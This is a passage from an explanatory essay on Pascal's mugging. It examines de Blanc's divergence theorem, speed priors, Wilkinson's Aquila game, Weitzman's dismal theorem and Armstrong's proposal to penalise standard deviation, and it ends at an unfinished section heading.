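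For each j, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then produces perceptions that guarantee a utility of at least B(j), whatever the agent does. Such an environment predicts the agent's past perceptions with certainty, so taking them into account can only raise its probability. As before, infinitely many terms are at least 1. The result for each policy depends on where utility is unbounded:

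| Utility | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| Computably unbounded above | +∞ or undefined |
| Computably unbounded below | −∞ or undefined |
| Computably unbounded both above and below | undefined |

The first row leaves two possibilities because the proof shows only that the gains add up to infinity. If utility also has a lower limit, the losses are finite and every policy has an expected utility of +∞. The abstract of the 2009 paper states that the expected utility of any policy is undefined if utility is unbounded, which is stronger than what the theorem proves.

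The theorem therefore implies that expected utility cannot rank paying the mugger against refusing, not that the agent pays. Leaving out the environments in de Blanc's proof, which give every policy the same utility, and comparing the options on the rest does not avoid this. A small change to the construction gives environments that produce the valuable perceptions only if the agent hands over the wallet, and dull ones otherwise. Infinitely many of these each add at least 1 util to the advantage of paying, while infinitely many others, which reward keeping the wallet, each add at least 1 util to the advantage of refusing. The difference in expected utility is therefore also undefined, even when utility has a lower limit.

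### What the theorem does not rule out

De Blanc's theorem rules out finite expected utilities only for an agent that combines unbounded utility of the kind described above with a positive probability, above a computable floor, for every computable environment. It does not prove that unbounded utility is inconsistent in itself, although some people read it that way. If Pascal's credences about his future happy days followed a bell curve, he could value every day equally and still have a finite expected utility. An agent without finite expectations doesn't have to contradict itself either. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and rank options that lack finite expectations without giving them numerical expected values.

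De Blanc names four assumptions one could change. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, it could be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer hypotheses. He suggests that the simplest change may be to bound utility, which guarantees convergence.

His example of an uncomputable utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions. This has no upper limit, but de Blanc states that its expectation is finite for every policy. Whether that is true depends on the prior. In his sample prior, program number i has a weight proportional to 2^(−i), and specifying i takes only a little more than log₂ i bits. Program number 1,000 therefore adds roughly 10 bits of complexity, beyond a fixed overhead, at a weight of about 10^(−301). The weights shrink so much faster than the complexity grows that the sum for the expected utility converges.

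The example fails for Solomonoff's prior, where a program's weight depends on its length rather than its place in a list. Tadaki proves that expected complexity is infinite under this prior. His theorem also covers functions that grow more slowly, so even the expected logarithm of complexity is infinite. This happens only with priors that no computer can calculate. For a computable distribution, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that expected complexity is within a constant of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is often finite.

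An unbounded utility with a finite expectation does exist for Solomonoff's prior. Take the prior over whole numbers as Pascal's credence about how many happy days he will receive. Mark the point beyond which less than 1/2 of the weight remains, then the points for 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let the utility of n days be the number of marks below n. The probability that utility is at least m is then less than 1/2^m, so expected utility is less than

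1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

There are infinitely many marks, so utility has no ceiling, but no program can calculate where they all are. They are also extremely far apart. If a 200-bit program can print a number larger than n, then n happy days are worth less than 200 utils. Even a mugger's offer of 3^^^^3 happy days would therefore have little utility for Pascal.

### Penalties on time and memory

Solomonoff's prior depends only on a program's length, so a short program that would run for 3^^^^3 steps has as much weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. Yudkowsky considered penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory. Suppose a program of L bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^(−L)/t, and each util takes at least one step to produce. The program can then produce at most t utils, so it adds at most 2^(−L) to expected utility, and the total for all programs is at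 most 1.

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior because his proof needs a computable lower bound on each hypothesis's probability, and no program can calculate in general how long other programs will run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this type, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It makes the probability of anything that needs more than n units of computation inversely proportional to n. The programs that produce the busy beaver's enormous numbers therefore lose nearly all their weight. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) uses the speed prior in a calculation that divides the weight of such programs by their running time.

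The speed prior solves the problem only if large utilities require long computations. A program can print the message "you have saved 3^^^^3 people" almost instantly. If the agent's utility depends on its perceptions and it believes such messages, the speed prior will barely reduce the expected value of this message. The prior helps more if the agent cares about the people themselves and a program would have to simulate them one by one.

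Even then, hypotheses that require more computing resources may not be less likely to be true. Yudkowsky called the penalty a hack that solves the problem, and asked whether he should believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since that would take less memory to compute. Schmidhuber accepted some consequences of this kind. He predicted that a short, fast algorithm determines when neutrons decay, a process that physicists regard as random. He also put the probability that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has at no more than 2^(−n), unless its early states are unusually hard to compute. He acknowledged that these predictions differ from mainstream physics. He justified the prior by imagining a programmer with limited resources who computes every possible universe as efficiently as possible, which is a strong assumption to rely on when refusing the mugger.

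An agent with a speed prior can still learn from experience. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove that their version can learn to predict observations from any random process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. This guarantee may not cover our world because, as Yudkowsky points out, simulating real quantum physics takes exponentially more computation than simulating a rough copy of a human mind.

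A different penalty, the leverage penalty, lowers the prior probability that one person can affect vast numbers of others, whatever the computing cost.

### Observations and people

Solomonoff's prior assigns probabilities to observations, but the mugger threatens people his victim will never observe. One objection is therefore that nobody has shown the prior to be heavy-tailed over the number of people. The programs it covers can have any structure, and no general rule specifies how many people a given program contains.

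The 2009 theorem answers part of this objection. It proves that expected utility diverges for an agent that cares about its own perceptions, which are what the prior describes. De Blanc concedes that this may be the paper's most questionable assumption, and compares it to assuming that a person cares about perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. The theorem doesn't directly apply to an agent that cares about unseen people.

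Alex Mennen's post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) shows how such an agent might work. Its utility depends on its actions and on the program that runs the world, including the parts it cannot observe. Mennen wanted to keep the agent from tampering with its own inputs to see only good things. He assumed that utility was bounded because expected utility might not converge otherwise.

De Blanc's construction carries over to this setting if we also assume a mechanical recipe that takes any number n and writes a program for a world that fits the agent's evidence and contains at least n utils' worth of people. A program could then compute B(j), add that many utils' worth of people in some unseen region, and otherwise reproduce the agent's observations. The recipe adds only a fixed number of bits, so the sum diverges as before. Someone who denies that a program can contain people,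 or who thinks that a large population is worth little more than a small one, can reject the assumption. The objection therefore shows that the weight of the tail over people depends on a view about what programs contain and how much that is worth, but it does not show that the tail is light.

### Later work on AIXI's utility function

Standard AIXI does not have this problem, because its rewards come from a finite set and it discounts later rewards so that their total has an upper limit. The problem arises when someone replaces the rewards with a more general utility function. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Continuity here means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough.

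This condition also removes the divergence. Wyeth and Hutter allow only finitely many actions and perceptions at each step, and every continuous function on the resulting set of histories is bounded. The number of happy days before the first unhappy one is not continuous. As the first unhappy day comes later, a history matches an endless run of happy days for longer, but its utility grows without limit instead of approaching whatever finite utility the agent gives the endless run.

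Wyeth and Hutter require continuity to ensure that a best policy exists, a reason unrelated to Pascal's mugging. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but never acting earns nothing, so there is no best policy. Utility is bounded in this example, so a bound alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

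They also consider programs that stop producing observations partway through a history. One can treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. Their formula for the case of ignorance in effect assumes the worst possible continuation. This pessimism would not make an unbounded utility safe, because the environments in de Blanc's proof never stop producing observations and so leave no missing probability for it to apply to.

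## Whether real prospects have such tails

De Blanc's theorem concerns an agent that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and few people form their beliefs that way. Their expected values could still be undefined if ordinary beliefs about the future have heavy enough tails. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) argues that they do, and economists have had a similar dispute about climate change.

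### Two games with no expected value

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which rewards alternate with penalties. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The player therefore has a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of winning 8/3, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series

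1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the series approaches about 0.69. Taking two gains for every loss gives 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which approaches 1.04, and taking two losses for every gain gives 0.35. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity, although the game never changes. The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so the expected value is undefined. Nover and Hájek reject the reply that one order is privileged. A player who knew only the prizes and their probabilities would have no reason to prefer the order of the tosses, even though it may look natural.

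The Agnesi game pays an amount drawn from the Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1 on each side and therefore an undefined mean. The distribution's density, or probability per unit of value, is 1/(π(1 + v²)) at v.

A tiny chance of playing either game causes the same problem as playing it for certain. Suppose an option gives a probability p of playing the Pasadena game and an ordinary outcome otherwise. The game contributes p × ∞, which is still infinite, to both the expected gains and the expected losses. The ordinary outcome cannot fix this, because an expectation totals gains and losses separately, so a gain elsewhere does not reduce the losses. The expected value is therefore undefined whether p is 1/2 or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Adding a separate payoff to the game doesn't help either, unless that payoff cancels the game's extreme results.

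### The bare possibility of such a game

Wilkinson starts from three claims that many philosophers accept together: that the value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives it contains, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. He also assumes that every outcome has finite value.

Suppose that a stranger might one day toss a coin and do good or harm on the scale of the Pasadena game. This is conceivable, so giving it a probability of exactly zero may seem overconfident. But any positive probability makes the expected value of the future undefined.

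Wilkinson does not think this argument is decisive. Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence includes everything they know, so anything incompatible with that knowledge has a probability of zero. Perhaps we know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, because it would break a law of physics that we know to be true. The same reply would answer Pascal's mugger, who also claims to break the laws of physics. But someone who is only almost certain of those laws cannot use it.

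A person can also treat every amount of value as possible without giving weight to every distribution over outcomes, and so can give the Pasadena game no weight. A bell curve, for example, gives some probability to the future being better than any given level, but its mean is finite.

Hájek and Smithson (2012), in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, suggest a compromise in which a person holds a range of probabilities for the game instead of a single number. The top of the range is positive, which keeps the person open-minded, and the bottom is 0, which lets them use decision theory. But only 0 gives a defined expected value, so in practice the person decides as if the game were impossible.

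### Isolated clusters of life

In his main argument, Wilkinson replaces the stranger with a model of the distant future. The model begins at a time after which we can make no specific predictions, perhaps 1,000 or a billion years from now. He thinks it would be wildly overconfident to say that life has no chance of surviving until then.

By that time, life might exist in many separate clusters, such as planets in different galaxies. The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant clusters so far apart that nothing in one can affect another, so a disaster in one will leave the others unharmed. In the model, the clusters follow a birth-and-death process. Each cluster has a constant chance per year of founding another and an equal or smaller constant chance of dying out.

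The total value is the number of cluster-years multiplied by the average value of a cluster-year. (Ten clusters that each last 1,000 years make 10,000 cluster-years.) At first Wilkinson assumes that this average is equally likely to be good or bad, and by the same amount. The exact distribution is complicated, so he replaces it with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game, whose density is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2))

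where a and b are positive constants. The probability of a result above v falls like v^(−1/2), so the tail index is 1/2 on each side. These tails are heavier than those of the Pasadena and Agnesi games, and the expected value is again undefined.

The index of 1/2 comes from a random walk. If a new cluster is exactly as likely as an extinction, each event raises or lowers the number of clusters by one with equal probability, and the process ends when the number reaches zero. The chance that such a walk lasts more than n steps falls like 1/√n. Each step adds the same number of cluster-years on average, because doubling the number of clusters halves the average wait for the next event. The total number of cluster-years therefore has the same tail index as the number of steps.

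Suppose that each cluster founds another about once per million years and dies out at the same rate. If we start with one cluster, the chance that any remain after a billion years is about 1 in 1,000. But if any do remain, there are about 1,000 on average. Most histories are short, and the rare long ones account for nearly all of the expected cluster-years.

Good futures may be more likely than bad ones, since most civilisations presumably try to make their descendants happy. Wilkinson allows for this with the Skewed Aquila game, which uses a constant a₁ for gains and a different constant a₂ for losses. If good futures are nine times as likely as bad ones, a₁ is nine times a₂. The expected gains and losses are still both infinite, so the future's expected value is undefined unless we rule out bad futures altogether.

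Any positive credence in such a model affects every choice, because every option leads to a future that includes this possibility. No option then has an expected value, so expected value theory can't rank any option as better than or equal to another. It can't rank two breakfast cereals as equally good, even if they have the same effect on the future. It also can't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, even if the rescue would add the same value to every possible outcome.

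Wilkinson considers this absurd. One way to avoid it is to use a utility function that flattens out for extreme values, but he prefers a stronger rule that agrees with expected value theory wherever expected values exist. If Pascal cares impartially about everyone who will ever live, he can no longer calculate whether to pay the mugger. If he cares only about his own happy days, the distant future doesn't affect his calculation.

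### How much depends on equal rates

The Aquila game resembles the exact model only when the birth rate and the death rate are equal. Let λ be the rate at which each cluster founds new ones and μ the rate at which each dies out. For a large number of cluster-years w, the exact density that Wilkinson gives is proportional to

w^(−3/2) × e^(−(√μ − √λ)² w)

The exponential factor is always 1 if the rates are equal. Otherwise it eventually shrinks faster than any power law, so the tail is not heavy.

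If the death rate μ exceeds the birth rate λ, the expected number of cluster-years is finite. As *A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (2022) explains, the average population falls like e^(−(μ−λ)t), which adds up over all time to 1/(μ − λ) cluster-years for each initial cluster. With one death and 0.99 births per cluster per million years, the expected total is 100 million cluster-years. The tail looks like the Aquila game's up to about 40 billion cluster-years and then falls off exponentially.

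If births exceed deaths, the clusters may never die out. *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) gives the probability of extinction from a single cluster as μ/λ. With 1.01 births for each death, there is about a 1 per cent chance of endless survival, which means infinitely many cluster-years. The exact density, which comes from work by Donald McNeil, leaves these histories out. As Gani and McNeil explain in *Joint distributions of random variables and their integrals*, he followed such processes only until they reached zero.

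| Rates | Histories that end | Chance of never ending | Expected cluster-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths exceed births | Exponential tail | 0 | 1/(μ − λ) |
| Equal | Tail index 1/2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Births exceed deaths | Exponential tail | 1 − μ/λ | Infinite |

Wilkinson assumes that the birth rate is at least as high as the death rate and that no outcome has infinite value. In the model, both assumptions hold only if the two rates are exactly equal. Someone with a simplicity prior might give exact equality a positive probability, since it takes few bits to specify that two rates are the same. But someone who spreads their credence smoothly over the possible rates would give it zero probability.

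Uncertainty about the rates can restore the result even if they aren't exactly equal. Suppose someone is sure that deaths exceed births, and thinks the difference is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.1 per million years. The expected number of cluster-years is the average of 1/(μ − λ) over this range. Differences between 0.05 and 0.1 contribute about 7 million cluster-years, those between 0.025 and 0.05 contribute another 7 million, and so does each further halving, so the total is infinite. If good and bad futures are both possible, the expected value is undefined. The tail is still lighter than the Aquila game's. For a fixed death rate, its index is 1, the borderline for an infinite mean. If this person's credence instead shrank in proportion to the difference as it approached zero, the expected total would be only 20 million cluster-years.

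This is a strange set of beliefs, because it gives substantial weight to tiny excesses of deaths over births but none to the reverse. Most people who were unsure about the rates would think births might exceed deaths. They would then have to give some probability to both infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes, which would make their expected value undefined. But Wilkinson set out to avoid infinite value, which is the difficulty in Pascal's wager.

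Wilkinson considers the objection that isolation gives no protection against a catastrophe that could destroy every cluster at once. He replies that such catastrophes may be physically impossible. If deaths exceed births, he needs some probability that the risk is exactly zero, because a shared risk of h per year reduces the expected total to 1/(μ − λ + h), and this has a finite average if credence is spread smoothly over small values of both h and μ − λ.

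If births exceed deaths, though, the catastrophe helps his case. It eventually ends every history, so no outcome has infinite value. If the number of clusters grows at a rate g until then, and the risk of catastrophe is h, the probability of more than w cluster-years falls roughly like w^(−h/g), because the catastrophe must not occur for a time proportional to the logarithm of w. The expected total is infinite whenever growth is at least as fast as the risk, so births and deaths don't have to be finely balanced. With growth of 1 per cent per million years and a risk of 0.5 per cent, the tail index is 1/2, the same as in the Aquila game.

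The Aquila game does need room for any number of clusters. The accelerating expansion that isolates the clusters also leaves only a finite number of galaxies within reach, and a fixed limit on the number of clusters would make the expected total finite. Wilkinson answers that we do not know that growth must stop, and mentions the speculative possibility of creating new universes. He also notes, correctly, that the game does not require endless exponential growth, but its long histories still contain more clusters than any fixed limit would allow. It may be wildly overconfident to deny that life will survive the next thousand years, but it is much less so to deny that life could ever occupy an unlimited number of places. Someone who claims to know that nobody will play the Pasadena game could reasonably make the second denial too.

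### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2009), derives an infinite expectation from a more ordinary kind of ignorance. Its model compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after climate damage. Utility is C^(1−α)/(1−α), where α measures aversion to risk, so the marginal utility of future consumption, the value of one extra unit, is C^(−α). When α is 2, a society reduced to a hundredth of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as much as we do.

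If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s, expected marginal utility is finite. But if people have to estimate s from n past observations, starting from a prior proportional to s^(−k), their forecast for the logarithm of C is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve when n is large but has power-law tails. Each one-unit fall in the logarithm multiplies marginal utility by e^α, while the probability shrinks only as a power of the total fall. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite, however many observations people have.

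The power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so the probability that 1/C exceeds x falls only like a power of log x. This gives 1/C a tail index of 0, like Solomonoff's prior. Weitzman notes that only a prior that falls faster than any power of s could remove the infinity. For the bell curve, the prior would have to fall about as fast as e^(−α²s²/2), which amounts to near certainty that s is not large.

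To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, which he derives from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. By his dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as this valuation rises and the floor approaches zero. When α is 2, valuing survival at 100 times annual consumption per person puts the floor at about 0.01. Raising the valuation to 1,000 times lowers the floor to about 0.001 and raises marginal utility there from about 10,000 to about a million. The finite answer may therefore depend mostly on the value placed on survival, which nobody knows.

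The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not hold in many uncertain situations. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under such a function, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact is 10^(−1,000,000). This is Pascal's mugging with a threat in place of a reward, and Nordhaus took it as a reason to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

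Nordhaus also works out how heavy the tail must be to give an infinite expectation when consumption itself follows a power law near zero. If 1/C has tail index a, expected marginal utility is finite only if a > α, and expected utility only if a > α − 1. These are the usual conditions for finite moments, since marginal utility is 1/C raised to the power α. A power-law tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if it is heavy enough relative to people's risk aversion, α.

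Nordhaus estimated the index from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15 per cent, he got 4.22. Taking 3 as an illustrative figure, he concluded that α would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe. But the slope he measured is the tail index a, and he used it as the exponent of the density, which is a − 1. The threshold should therefore be 3. For collapses of more than 70 per cent, the part of the tail that matters most, he estimated an index of only 2.36, with a standard error of at least 0.75. That is only slightly above 2, the value both he and Weitzman have used for α. The data also come from national disasters in a world where other countries could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

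The two economists also disagree about whether physics limits the damage. Weitzman's rough guess was a 1 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for a ceiling of about 12°C, which he thought ruled out an infinite expectation. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered that a limit on temperature does not usefully limit the loss of welfare. Economists estimate the harm from 12°C of warming by extrapolating from much smaller changes, so a ceiling on warming does not settle the matter.

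Even if the expected loss were infinite, a government could not choose a policy from that fact alone. As Nordhaus points out, the dismal theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the losses they cause would be the same under every policy and should not affect the choice between them. Expected utility alone cannot support that conclusion when every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, because the shared losses cannot be subtracted. Expected value theory has the same problem when someone chooses a breakfast cereal, because it cannot set aside the future that the options share.

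## Variance, skewness or tail weight

People who blame the shape of the distribution for Pascal's mugging disagree about which feature is at fault. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015), one person wrote that muggings tend to appear when utility can have infinite variance. Another replied that variance is not the main concern, and that "what you want is a gargantuan skew". Infinite variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mugging, but a very large finite variance could still be the reason the mugger's offer is bad.

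### Three bets with the same mean and spread

Bostrom's mugger offers the first of these bets. The other two have the same mean and almost exactly the same standard deviation.

| Bet | Possible results, in utils | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁸ with probability 10⁻¹⁶, otherwise 0 | 100 | about 10¹⁰ | about 10⁸ |
| B | 100 + 10¹⁰ or 100 − 10¹⁰, with equal probability | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
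| C | 200 − 10¹⁸ with probability 10⁻¹⁶, otherwise 200 | 100 | about 10¹⁰ | about −10⁸ |

An agent who maximises expected utility would give up a wallet worth 1 util for any of these bets. Most people would probably refuse both A and B, but for different reasons. With A, Pascal will almost certainly lose his wallet and get nothing. With B, he has an even chance of losing about 10 billion happy days, or 27 million years. Bet C is more like an everyday risk, such as crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill, because it almost certainly yields 200 utils but carries a tiny chance of catastrophe.

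A dislike of variance explains why someone would refuse B. But it can't explain why A looks foolish and C looks tolerable, because C is 200 minus A and so has the same variance.

### The case for penalising spread

Someone can value every happy day equally and still dislike uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coffee drinker who enjoys each of her first several cups as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at something very valuable. Expected utility theory can represent her caution only as diminishing returns to coffee, even though she values those cups equally. Some decision theorists therefore want a rule that accounts for risk directly, such as risk-weighted utility, which can give less weight to gains that occur only in the best cases.

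Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in 2009, in the discussion under *Extreme risks when not to use expected utility*. The agent subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, where k shrinks towards zero for situations that come up often. If k is 0.1, bet A scores

100 − 0.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ −1 billion

and Pascal keeps his wallet. Any k above about 10⁻⁸ would be enough.

Armstrong preferred the standard deviation to the variance because it has the same units as the mean. The choice also affects what happens when bets are repeated. Over n independent copies of a bet, the total mean grows in proportion to n but the total standard deviation only in proportion to √n. If Pascal applies a fixed k to the total standard deviation, the penalty per bet shrinks like 1/√n. The total variance grows in proportion to n, so a penalty on variance stays the same per bet. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*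 (2018) characterises mean-variance preferences by three properties, one of which is this additivity. Two independent gambles together are worth the sum of their separate values, so someone with such preferences who turns down a bet once would also turn down a trillion copies of it.

The fading penalty reflects a more general argument, which Armstrong set out in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He drops independence, keeps the other three axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, takes a utility function as given, and adds two weaker conditions:

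- A lottery whose standard deviation is small enough relative to its mean is worth almost as much as receiving that mean for certain. More exactly, for any fraction ε there is some δ such that a lottery with mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ is better than a sure (1 − ε)μ.
- The agent does not love risk, so a lottery with a positive mean μ is never better than a sure μ.

Suppose the agent will face n independent lotteries, each with mean β and a standard deviation below some limit K. If it accepts them all, the total has mean nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. Once n exceeds (K/βδ)², the standard deviation is less than δ times the mean, so accepting everything is better than a sure (1 − ε)nβ. If the agent refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the mean of the rest would be below (1 − ε)nβ. Since the agent doesn't love risk, refusing that many is worse than accepting them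 all. So it must accept nearly all of them, just as an expected utility maximiser would.

The number of lotteries this takes depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. For raffle tickets with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, a δ of 0.1 requires 10,000 tickets. For bet A the ratio is 10⁸, so the same δ requires 10¹⁸ offers. At one offer per second, this would take more than twice the age of the universe.

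*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes two weaknesses that such arguments often have. People almost never face the same decision repeatedly, and the law of large numbers describes only the limit. A strategy of minimising expected utility for the first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions and maximising it afterwards would have the same long-run average as always maximising it. Armstrong's argument does better on both counts, since the lotteries can differ and the required number is finite. But under his argument the agent can still refuse a small fraction of the lotteries, and these could include every mugging it faces.

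Armstrong accepted this. His *In conclusion* (2009) says that someone who expects to meet the mugger 3^^^3 times has to use expected utility, but that someone who doesn't is free to penalise "monstrously large standard deviations" while they remain rare. As a more ordinary example, he thought that the Singularity Institute, a research charity, would get increasing returns from a larger budget, so that expected utility favoured spending its income on lottery tickets. He would still have been disappointed if it had done so. But the obvious objection to that plan, as to bet A, is that the charity would almost certainly lose all its money. Bets B and C show that a large standard deviation does not imply a near-certain loss.

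Another of his examples supports the rule even less. He compared giving one util to everyone on Earth with giving slightly over 12 billion utils to one random person and taking one util from everyone else. He assumed a world population of about six billion, so the total gain is almost the same in both cases, and it is certain in both. As a commenter pointed out, the projects differ in how fairly they distribute the gains, so the example has little bearing on uncertainty over total utility.

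### Refusing free tickets

Another commenter found a serious problem with the rule, which can reject a gamble that has no downside. Suppose k is 0.1 and someone offers Pascal a free ticket with a 0.005 chance of winning 1 util. The standard deviation is about 0.07, so the ticket's score is 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.07 = −0.002, and Pascal turns it down.

Raising the prize doesn't help. For a chance p of winning z utils, the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to z, and the score is

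z × (p − k√(p(1 − p)))

Whether this is positive depends only on p. If k is 0.1, Pascal refuses every free ticket with less than a 1 in 101 chance of winning, however large the prize. This violates the independence axiom. Pascal prefers 1 util to nothing, so the axiom requires him to prefer a 0.005 chance of 1 util to nothing as well, but he refuses it.

The insurance theorist Karl Borch had described a more general form of the problem in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate it with two tickets that each lose 5 half the time. The first otherwise pays 25 and the second pays 45, so the second is obviously better. Their means are 10 and 20 and their standard deviations are 15 and 25, so subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives both a score of −5. Borch's formulas produce such a pair when any positive number k of standard deviations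 is subtracted, with a winning probability of k²/(1 + k²), which is also the probability below which Pascal refuses free tickets. Borch concluded that nobody can rationally be indifferent between different combinations of mean and standard deviation. Johnstone and Lindley think this is too strong, because someone can be indifferent between particular gambles with those means and standard deviations, but not between all such gambles. Their weaker claim still rules out Armstrong's rule as a general theory, because the rule depends only on the mean and standard deviation.

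The objection also applies to the mugger's own offer. Suppose he offers bet A without asking for the wallet. With k at 0.1, the bet's score is still about minus a billion, so Pascal refuses a gift that cannot harm him. A good reason to keep the wallet should depend on the mugger asking for it, but the standard deviation is the same whether he asks or not.

Armstrong replied that refusing a few tickets with minute payoffs is worthwhile if it lets Pascal escape the mugger. He added that k would be far below 0.1 for a ticket like this, because he had probably already faced over a million gambles with larger standard deviations. To calculate k, he suggested adding m to 1/k for each earlier gamble whose standard deviation is m times the ticket's. He had not checked the mathematics, but the formula works for small prizes. Under it, Pascal accepts a free long shot whenever the prize is smaller than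 the sum of the standard deviations of those earlier gambles. A million gambles with standard deviations above 0.1 add up to more than 100,000 utils, so he would take the 1-util ticket. But a prize of 10¹⁸ utils exceeds any sum he is likely to have accumulated, so he would still refuse the mugger's gift.

Every penalty that grows in proportion to the stakes has this difficulty. If a chance p of a prize has a negative score, Pascal refuses it even when it is free. If the score is positive, it grows with the prize, so a mugger to whom Pascal gives a fixed credence of p can get his wallet, however much is in it, by promising enough.

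*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* takes the second option. Its rule subtracts from the mean a multiple ρ of the mean absolute semideviation, which is the average shortfall below the mean, counting results above the mean as zero. ρ cannot exceed 1, and an agent who follows the rule never prefers an option that is worse at every level. For bet A the semideviation is about 100, so if ρ is 0.9, the bet is worth about 10 utils instead of 100, which is still enough for Pascal to hand over his wallet.

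Penalising variance instead has another problem, because variance grows with the square of the stakes. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, point out that a rule based on mean and variance does not always favour having more. In their example, one investment pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, and another pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. The second is never worse, but its ratio of mean to standard deviation is lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.81. An investor could get a higher ratio than either by taking the second investment and giving away 0.9 whenever it pays 2.4.

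The repaired rule lets the investor set aside part of any gain before calculating the mean minus half the variance. Pascal could then accept the mugger's gift and still keep his wallet. He would set aside all but about 1 util of the prize, making the offer worth about half of 10⁻¹⁶ utils however much the mugger promises. But this protection comes from a ceiling, since Černý and colleagues show that the rule is closely related to maximising the expectation of a utility function that stops rising at a fixed level of wealth.

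### Threats and infinite variance

Yudkowsky's original mugger makes a threat, and a dislike of variance makes Pascal more vulnerable to threats because refusing is the high-variance option. Suppose he gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to a threat of z unhappy days if he refuses to pay, and thinks he will be safe if he pays. An expected utility maximiser hands over a wallet worth 1 util once z exceeds 10¹⁶. With a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations, Pascal hands it over once z exceeds about 10⁹, a threat 10 million times smaller. The repaired variance rule makes him more vulnerable still, because it caps gains but not losses. Under that rule, he would give in to a threat of about 140 million unhappy days.

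The standard-deviation rule also breaks down when variance is infinite. A gift with a Pareto distribution and a tail index of 1.5 is always worth at least 1 util. But its standard deviation is infinite, so its score is minus infinity for any fixed positive k, and Pascal would give up any finite amount to avoid receiving it. For the St Petersburg game, the score is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

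If every option leads to a future that includes an independent gamble with infinite variance and a finite mean, the standard-deviation rule gives them all a score of minus infinity. Expected utility theory can still rank these options. It fails only when the tail index falls to 1, whereas the standard-deviation rule fails at 2, so Pascal would be switching to a rule that fails in more cases.

Armstrong's aggregation argument also assumes finite variance, since it uses the limit K. But the reasoning behind it doesn't require finite variance, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean.

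In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong notes that the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, exists whenever the mean does. It is 10¹⁰ for bet B (the coin flip) but only about 200 for bet A (the mugger's offer) and bet C. By this measure, bet A has a fifty-millionth of the spread of bet B. Bet A's standard deviation is enormous because squaring the distances gives extra weight to the rare prize. Whether bet A counts as widely spread therefore depends on the measure.

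### What skewness explains

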